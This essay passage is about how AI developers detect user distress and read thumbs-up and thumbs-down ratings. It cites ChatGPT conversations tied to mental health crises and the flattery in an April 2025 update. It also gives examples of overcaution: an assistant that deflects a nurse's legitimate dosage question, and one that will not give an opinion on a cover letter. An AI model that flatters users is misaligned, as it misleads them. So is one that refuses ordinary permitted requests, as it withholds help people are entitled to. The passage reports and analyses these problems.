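OpenAI's experience shows how much a company can miss when it doesn't look for distress in conversations. In March 2025 its leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that nearly 50 people had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. When OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis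 or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A count of reports would probably have missed these people, though the signs don't show that ChatGPT caused their illness.

A developer can look for such cases in a random sample of conversations, using software that summarises patterns without showing staff the text, as Anthropic did. This method still undercounts them, because many people never return to the conversation to say what went wrong.

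### What ratings still catch

Ratings are worth collecting despite these problems. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Users know what they were trying to do, and an expert grader often doesn't. If a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug and the assistant tells her to consult a professional, a grader may approve of the caution, but the nurse will rightly give the reply a thumbs-down.

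Measures meant to protect users need this check as well. In the Anthropic experiment, an assistant could avoid a disempowering reply by refusing to answer or by turning the question back to the user's own values. A developer that rewarded only the avoidance of disempowering replies might produce an assistant that won't give an opinion on a cover letter. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for disempowering conversations could partly reflect a robust human desire to defer. People often have good reasons to take advice.

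Users also helped expose the April 2025 update when the most vocal of them complained about the flattery right away. Their written complaints contained information that a count of thumbs ratings had lost. A developer can therefore get more from thumbs-down ratings by reading a sample of the replies that received them, separating the replies that failed from those that were correct but unwelcome, and training only against the failures.
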